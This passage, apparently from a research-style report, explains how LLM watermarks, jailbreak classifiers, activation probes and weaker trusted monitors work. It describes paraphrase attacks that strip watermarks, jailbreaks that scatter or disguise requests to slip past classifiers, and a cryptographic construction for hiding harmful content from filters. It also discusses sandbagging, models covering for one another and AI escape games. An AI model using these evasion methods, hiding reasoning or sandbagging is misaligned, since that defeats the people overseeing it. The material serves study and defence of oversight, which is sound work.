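| Adaptive, which marks only places with many plausible next words | Rewriting the whole document | 45% | 18% |

Ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination, so the last column is imprecise. But it shows that a weak attacker using this method fails more often than it succeeds.

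The study deliberately used attackers weaker than the watermarked model. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that an equally capable attacker could ignore the watermarked answer and write a new one. Their results therefore measure how much protection a capability gap provides, and that protection should shrink as attackers get better editors and judges. They acknowledge that cheap reasoning models or specialised judges could make the attack viable.

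### Paraphrasing and models trained to remove marks

An attacker can ask another model to reword the whole text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for models that route each token through a few of many specialised components. After a single paraphrase by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught fell to 35% for one model and 57% for another. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had never carried the watermark. The paraphrases stayed much closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt did.

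Some watermarks survive rewriting better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to add three types of watermark to its text when instructed. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the detector still ranked a marked text above an unmarked one 80% to 87% of the time, compared with over 99% before paraphrasing. Summarising a text and expanding it again reduced this to 60% for one type of watermark, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These figures can overstate a detector's usefulness, because a school that tolerates very few false accusations would miss many of the marked texts.

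Removing a watermark can make the text worse. In *Vaporizer* (2026), a test on 100 prompts, every successful attack made the text less faithful, less readable or less grammatical. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka expects that rewording Claude's text with an unwatermarked model could also make it worse, because an attacker who doesn't know where the mark is has to change many words. The amount of damage depends on the rewriter, since a model that writes about as well as Claude would have little trouble finding good replacements.

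Attackers can also train a small model specifically to evade watermark detection. In 2024, Diaa and colleagues trained open-weight models to reword watermarked text so that detectors would miss it, and found that models trained against one watermark also evaded others. As with GPT-Red and jailbreaks, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning would not reveal such a specialised skill.

Access to the detector helps attackers regardless of how capable their model is. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), an attacker with a private detector or key generated eight rewrites of each text and kept the one with the lowest watermark score. Detection fell to 3% for one method and 0% for another. Harel-Canada and colleagues found a smaller effect. Letting the attacker stop when the score was lowest raised the success rate, measured before human review, from 26% to 36%. Developers therefore have a reason to restrict access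 to their detectors, although that makes it harder for the public to check a text.

### Writing with an unmarked model

All these attacks are bypasses. Under parity, an attacker can instead use substitution and write the text with an unmarked open-weight model, so there is no watermark to remove. A negative result from Claude's detector doesn't distinguish text written by a human from text written by another company's model.

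Attackers can substitute an open-weight model for a watermarked one even while the best closed models remain stronger overall. Many uses that worry watermark designers, such as school essays, fake reviews and political posts, need only competent prose. If a text needs the stronger model's knowledge, an attacker can take facts and arguments from that model and have a weaker one write the text. The watermark is in the stronger model's wording, so it doesn't carry over to the new text.

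Rewording a text with another watermarked service is a less effective way to hide that AI wrote it. Anthropic notes that when Claude translates a text, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude generated every word. By the same reasoning, someone who has Gemini thoroughly rewrite an essay by Claude may replace Anthropic's watermark with Google's. As more services add watermarks, attackers depend more on models without them.

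### Marks in open-weight models

KGW and SynthID-Text add a watermark as the software picks each word. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. A developer that wants a more persistent watermark has to train the model so that its ordinary output contains one.

OpenMarkX watermarked the output of a released version of Llama-3-8B and kept the detector private. It compared its method with that of Gu and colleagues, who trained models in 2023 to imitate watermarked text. After one heavy paraphrase, a detector for one of Gu and colleagues' watermarks ranked watermarked text above unwatermarked text about 80% of the time.

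A mark in the weights survives copying but is much less likely to survive further training. Gu and colleagues reported that their models could lose the mark when trained on ordinary text. Users often fine-tune open-weight models, so some would remove the mark without intending to. A determined attacker could remove it deliberately, or use one of the capable unmarked models that are already public and no developer can recall.

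### The European marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes an amending regulation that gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

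The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. For most content that people can share online, it requires both a watermark and digitally signed information attached to the file. Plain text cannot carry attached information, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts are exempt.

The code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. The z-score formula suggests why. With half the vocabulary on the green list, 129 of 200 tokens (about 65%) must be green to reach a z-score of 4. A 50-token text would need 40 green tokens (80%), so the software would have to steer the model's word choices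 much more strongly.

Signatories must make their marks robust to paraphrasing and repeated translation, but only as far as technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own tests. The code also accepts that text watermarks may give misleading results, and allows companies to limit the detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for organisations of this kind and some business customers.

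A company can also log its model's output and compare suspicious texts with the log. This relies on the company's access to that output rather than on a capability gap. But logging raises privacy problems, and the code does not accept it as a replacement for marking.

The rules are weakest for open-weight models. The law firm William Fry explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, open-source AI systems have to mark their output like any other system. A company that offers a chatbot built on downloaded weights therefore has to add a mark, but the guidelines only encourage developers of the underlying models to build one in. Someone who runs the weights privately can still switch the watermark off, whatever the law requires.

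By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. Signatories to the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. As of September, the list did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, four Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. The law still applies to any generative system they offer in the EU.

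### Which users a watermark still catches

Watermarks work best against people who copy long passages from a marked service and change little. These include students who don't rewrite a generated essay and website owners who publish machine-written articles in bulk. Zhang and colleagues add that weak watermarks are also useful when there is no attacker, because developers can use them to keep machine-written text out of their training data.

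A watermark can also expose people who repeatedly rewrite watermarked text. Suppose a student submits ten paraphrased essays and the detector catches each with a probability of 35%, the lower rate in *WoE Wrote It?*. If the results are independent, the detector will flag at least three essays about 74% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one in 9,000 honest students submitting ten essays would get three or more flags. An investigator could also combine many short posts from one account. If 56% of the tokens are still green after rewriting, as in the earlier example, the z-score is only 1.7 for 200 tokens but reaches 4 at about 1,100. Neither method helps if the rewriting removes the pattern completely.

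A positive watermark result does not prove misconduct. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will submit a fully watermarked text, although the ideas are their own. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Schools and publishers that use such detectors therefore need to ask how a person used the model before drawing conclusions.

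Propagandists, fraudsters and other professionals have the strongest reasons to avoid detection, and they can run an unwatermarked model or pay someone who does. The watermark on a leading closed model affects them only while they need text from that model that they can't get elsewhere or reword themselves.

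## Classifiers that are weaker than the model they guard

A developer that runs its model as a service can use a classifier to check each request and answer, and to block misuse before the answer reaches the user. The classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards, so an attacker can look for requests that the model can interpret but the classifier cannot.

### Why developers use small classifiers

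Every exchange has to pass through the classifier, so checking adds to the cost of every answer, including harmless ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) estimates that checking everything with a model about as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of a service. Even a small model is expensive to run on all traffic. Anthropic found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%.

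Delay is another reason. Chatbots display an answer as they write it, so a classifier has to keep up with the text. If it falls behind, the user either waits or reads harmful material before the block takes effect.

A classifier also has to be right about harmless requests almost every time. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones will stop about 5,000 of them. Even if it catches all 100 harmful requests, about 98% of its flags will be mistakes.

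### How Constitutional Classifiers work

In early 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, named after a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what a model may help with. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, then trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request and the other checked the model's answer.

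Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions in a subject. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find one, but it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more compute. Participants in a public competition found one universal jailbreak.

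Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then found two ways around this design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. The disguises worked because the classifier that checked the answer could not see the request.

These attacks also made the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A jailbreak that reduces capability this much may leave an attacker no better off than using a weaker model without safeguards. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

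The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request in batches as the model writes it. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it took 50% more compute because a larger model had to check the answers.

One system reduces the compute needed by arranging two classifiers in a cascade. A small model checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a model three times its size. The small model can have a high false-positive rate because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the larger model uses 3, checking 100 exchanges takes 130 units, with 100 for the first stage and 30 for the second. Checking all of them with the larger model would take 300.

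### Probes on the model's activations

The final version replaces the small model with a probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is a constant. A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is this one sum for each token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

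Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger a block. They also gave more weight to the parts of an exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would have taught the probe to score those openings as partly harmful.

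On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

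final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. A strongly negative score from the second check can therefore outweigh a suspicious score from the probe.

### What the tests found

Anthropic paid people to attack each version and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

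| System | Computing cost (first-generation design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

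The evidence for better protection is weaker because the testers found few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first-generation design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Assuming the attempts were independent, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

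The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38% reported for the original system to 0.05%. The drop is about 32% when measured from the first-generation design's 0.073% refusal rate in the table.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one against the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The best attackers may therefore be able to find a universal jailbreak even when such a programme finds none.

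### Time-lock puzzles

Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt. Their proof needs a task that the guarded model has time to finish and the filter does not. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

To create the standard version, someone multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, a starting number and a number of steps. At each step, the solver squares the current number, divides by the product and keeps the remainder. Each step needs the previous result, so using more computers does not make the work much faster.

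Suppose the product is 77, the starting number is 2 and the puzzle has ten steps. The solver gets:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

At the third step, for example, 16² is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The solution is 16.

Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^(2^10), or 2^1024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find this number's remainder after division by 77 without doing all ten. They first calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler, the remainders of powers of 2 repeat whenever the exponent grows by 60, so they can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by 60. The solution is 2^4 = 16.

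The numbers in this example are so small that the sequence visibly repeats every four steps. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product with an ordinary computer. For a puzzle with a trillion steps, the creator can find the solution with a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else has to do a trillion squarings. As with most of cryptography, the puzzle's security rests on an unproven assumption that no faster method exists. A large quantum computer would break this version, although researchers have designed others that may resist one.

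### The theorem about prompt filters

Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The argument has four steps:

1. A program that writes harmless prompts makes random choices between words, as any language model does.
2. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request, encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other that the program might write.
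3. A specially constructed model works backwards from the prompt to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. A filter that is too slow to solve the puzzle in the time it has cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The second step relies on the freedom of word choice that SynthID-Text also uses to hide a watermark. The specially constructed model behaves exactly like a normal one on nearly all ordinary prompts, so testing it with them would reveal almost nothing.

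The conclusion limits how often any sufficiently fast filter can block the hidden requests:

share of hidden requests blocked ≤ share of harmless prompts blocked + δ

Here δ is a small number that shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get longer. A filter that blocks 0.05% of these harmless prompts could therefore block at most 0.05% plus δ of the hidden requests. To catch more, it would have to block more harmless prompts.

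In the theorem, a filter is "sufficiently fast" if it takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps when the model has time for about *t* steps. Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1, whose value the paper does not give. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were a trillion, the limit would be around a million steps. The theorem therefore does not cover a classifier that uses a quarter of the guarded model's computing power. Such a classifier would still fail against this construction if there is no faster way to do the squarings, because it would run out of time a quarter of the way through.

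In practice, a large model may understand a disguised request that a smaller filter misses.

The theorem shows that models like this can exist, but not that Claude or Gemini is one, or how many real jailbreaks a good classifier will miss. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. In their example, thieves stole over $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, using a flaw once considered theoretical. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it is little help in estimating how likely AI filters are to fail in a similar way.

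The paper also considers models that cooperate with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the model can decrypt the request without solving a puzzle, and a filter cannot detect the request even if it has much more computing power than the model. A developer would face this problem if someone had tampered with the model during training.

A filter could also rewrite each prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if the filter can make only certain edits and a watermark exists that survives all of them. But Zhang and colleagues' theorem suggests that few watermarks survive an editor that can change anything as long as it preserves the text's quality. A filter that rewrote prompts thoroughly might therefore remove the message, although it could also change what honest users are asking for.

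### How far probes escape the theorem

The theorem applies only to filters that cannot access the guarded model's parameters or activations, so it does not cover probes, which read activations. In the construction above, the model has to decrypt the harmful request before it can answer, so the request must appear somewhere in the model's calculations. A probe that reads the activations at that point doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because the guarded model has already solved it.

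A probe can therefore use very little compute without being subject to the theorem's limit. Unlike a separate classifier, it also benefits when the guarded model improves, because once the developer retrains the probe, it reads the new model's activations.

Even so, a probe is not guaranteed to recognise a harmful request. Someone who built a model to deceive its developer might design it so that a simple weighted sum of its activations revealed nothing. For ordinary models, whether a probe works has to be tested by experiment. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer, and its tests found few vulnerabilities, which is consistent with that.

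Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion after building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Adding Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure reduced errors further, though the margin of error was wide. But their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

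The probes were also less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Those trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, partly because many designs average over the whole text. If 20 tokens in a 100,000-token document are harmful, they make up only 0.02% of the weight in a simple average. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens or short passages instead worked better.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo causes a large shift in the activations at the misspelled token, but the shift fades quickly over the following tokens. Many probes read only the last token of a prompt, so a typo near the end could affect them without changing what the user means.

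Like other external safeguards, a probe is also easy to remove from an open-weight model.

### Why an equally capable output filter can still fail

Ball and colleagues prove that, for filters that check a model's answers, using a stronger filter does not always work. Their second theorem applies even to filters with more computing power than the guarded model, so the filter's relative weakness is not the only problem.

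This is because creating a time-lock puzzle is much easier than solving it. In the earlier example, a model that chose 7 and 11 itself could produce the puzzle and its solution almost immediately. It could then hide something harmful in an answer, using a puzzle so long that neither the model nor the filter could ever solve it. The filter would have to recover the hidden content from the answer alone, without the shortcut the model used.

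This matters when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients. Even a reader as capable as the plan's author might not notice the effect until a company carried out the plan. In the theorem, an imaginary judge that can solve the puzzle stands in for these real-world consequences.

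The theorem is less worrying for ordinary misuse. A criminal who asks for instructions has to understand the answer, so a filter with the same knowledge and computing power could usually understand it too, unless the criminal shares a secret code with the model. The theorem is more relevant to a model that causes harm on its own, because that harm can occur without anyone being able to read the hidden content.

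### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was open to everyone and came with new classifiers. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

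For cybersecurity, Fable 5 uses the design described above, with a probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The protection relies on a capability gap between the guarded model and its replacement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows that the size of this gap depends on the task:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known software vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
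| Milestones reached in attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Turning known Firefox crashes into a complete working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |

If a classifier misses a request to reproduce a known vulnerability, an attacker gains little beyond what Opus 4.8 would have provided. Missing a request to turn one into a working attack is much more serious.

Before the launch, Anthropic used an automated attacker, based on Opus 4.7 and trained not to refuse, to try to get several Claude models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The drop with Fable 5 could come from the new classifiers or from the model's greater capability, since the curve from Panfilov and colleagues also predicts a lower success rate against a more capable target. Both changed at once, so the test does not separate their effects.

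Human attackers had mixed success. In a public competition against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after a block, as real attackers might. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but it had not reliably completed a long attack by launch. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of top experts working continuously, and planned to fix any universal jailbreak that became public.

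The classifiers could also be slow to act. In the Chrome test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average.

Another classifier covered requests about building advanced AI models, and at first it worked without telling users. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic called the choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible within days, giving up the advantage of secrecy.

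### The suspension and redeployment

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

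Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

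On this evidence, the jailbreak did bypass Fable 5's safeguards but gave attackers nothing they could not have obtained from other models. However, the evidence comes from the company whose product was suspended. The post also does not explain how much guidance the other models received, and a model can find a vulnerability more easily when someone has already pointed it to the right code.

The government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Officials who saw a newly released model produce attack code could not immediately know whether the same method would unlock the model's strongest abilities. Anthropic has since tried to address this problem with a draft severity scale.

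The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not show how well the classifier handles unreported methods.

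### The safety margin and its cost

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only low-risk help, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic places the Amazon jailbreak in this category.

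Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and the July classifier blocked still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published the rate after redeployment. At launch, it reported only that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the classifiers. If a typical session had 20 exchanges and flags occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, five times the refusal rate of the earlier system. But Fable 5's classifiers cover many more subjects, and some of those flags were correct.

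The safeguards affected biologists more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the launch version blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. The company accepted this because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional researchers could not rely on it.

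The August update shows that a developer can reduce false alarms by training the classifier to make finer distinctions, rather than just by raising the threshold. But each harmful request the classifier misses is more dangerous when the model is more capable. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities. It reported fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, but more than with Opus 5.

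The right threshold also depends on what other companies release. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but not those that only Fable 5 can. As other models catch up, the classifier should allow more requests. But it has to judge each request before anyone knows what vulnerabilities the code contains or how hard they are to find.

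## Monitoring a strong model with a weaker trusted one

AI companies let agents write code, run experiments and manage computing clusters internally. To catch sabotage, a developer can have a trusted monitor, usually an older model, read records of the agents' actions and flag anything suspicious.

The potential attacker is the stronger model being monitored, so the defender is at a capability disadvantage from the start, regardless of which models outsiders can download. The gap widens whenever the developer improves the stronger model but keeps the old monitor.

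By August 2026 Anthropic was using Opus 4.8 for part of its internal monitoring, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report. In the Firefox test described earlier, Opus 4.8 produced working attacks about a tenth as often as Mythos 5. A monitor has to recognise such an attack, even if it couldn't write one. The developer could switch to a newer monitor but would then need a reason to trust that model too.

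### Why a developer might trust the weaker model more

A weak model is trusted mostly because of its limited ability. It would struggle to plan a deception, keep it up over many steps and leave no trace, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose any bad intentions. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested a related skill, completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the models reasoned at length, earlier Claude models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time.

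A stronger model can also be more dangerous without being less well aligned. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. Staff used it more broadly, often with more access and less supervision, so its rare failures could do more damage.

Even a monitor that sometimes misbehaves can be useful if it fails independently of the agent. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and the monitor ignores misbehaviour one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, misbehaviour goes unreported in one task out of 10 million. If the same circumstances trigger both failures, the figure could be as high as one in 10,000.

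Models from the same company may well share flaws. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (training by trial and reward), a technical error exposed the model's private reasoning to the software that assigned rewards. The same error affected Opus 4.6, which Anthropic then used to monitor Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also looked for signs that its models were covering for one another. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they picked without relying on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. They also saw nothing worrying in small tests where a model acting as monitor had a motive to overlook another copy's bad behaviour. But Opus 4.6 did most of the grading in those tests, and the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

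### Oversight as a game

Early research gave some reason for optimism about weak overseers. In 2023, Burns et al. studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes becomes more accurate than the labels. In 2024, Kenton et al. and Khan et al. found that a weak judge can become more accurate by interacting with stronger models that debate a question.

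Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and had up to 14 models play both roles. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another:

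probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the games. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until models were capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off when further ability no longer helped. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern, levelling off when models found the perfect strategy.

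The four main games were closer to real oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate of oversight if the overseer's general rating were 400 points below the opponent's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who benefits more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group by discussion and voting | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
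| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The other figures are close to the 9% from the formula, but the method doesn't guarantee this, because a 400-point gap in general ratings can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in playing strength, depending on the game.

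In Debate and Wargames, the opponents' ratings hardly changed with their general ability. Within the range tested, the overseer's own ability therefore mattered more than the size of the gap between it and its opponent. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

The percentages in the table also assume that the developer can divide the gap into steps. In this method, called nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose one point of general rating adds one point of playing strength on both sides, and the total gap is 400 points:

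| Advantage in the game at equal general ability | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 24% × 24% = 6% |
| Overseer ahead by 400 points | 50% | 76% × 76% = 58% |

Extra steps help in this example only when the overseer already has the advantage in the game. With larger gaps, the benefit can be much greater. In some cases Engels and colleagues calculated, extra steps raised the chance of success from about 5% to 95%.

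The estimates are a weak guide to real monitoring. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The researchers also told the models to act deceptively, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. The experiments date from early 2025, and today's models may have different strengths.

### When checking is easier than doing

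A weaker model can monitor a stronger one if checking a piece of work takes less ability than producing it. For example, most people can check a completed sudoku, even if they could not have solved it. Similarly, an agent's unauthorised deletion of files may be obvious from the commands it ran, however clever the agent is.

Checking an output can also be harder than producing it, which the theorem on output filters in the previous section proves for specially constructed models. A more ordinary problem is a bad argument for a plausible conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) studies such arguments using errors in hard technical problems. A monitor that checks only whether the conclusion looks acceptable will pass all of them. To catch the error, the monitor has to follow the reasoning, which may take nearly as much expertise as writing a correct argument.

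Sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work, is especially hard to detect because it can look like an honest failure. Anthropic believes its monitors have a high chance of catching most kinds of misbehaviour by a coding agent, but makes an exception for strategic sandbagging. If an agent reports that a promising safety technique didn't work, the monitor may be unable to distinguish a real failure from a deliberate one.

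### Reading the stronger model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor that reads it may find a plan that the action alone would not reveal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to watch the more capable o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o was an effective monitor when it could read o3-mini's reasoning. Reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only actions and outputs.

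*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured what a monitor misses when it cannot read a model's reasoning. The researchers gave open-weight models misleading hints and checked whether the models acknowledged being influenced. When a model acknowledged this in its reasoning, a monitor that read only the final answer missed it 55.4% of the time. For two of the models, the figure was over 90%. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, the model mentioned it in neither its reasoning nor its answer, so reading both would not have helped.

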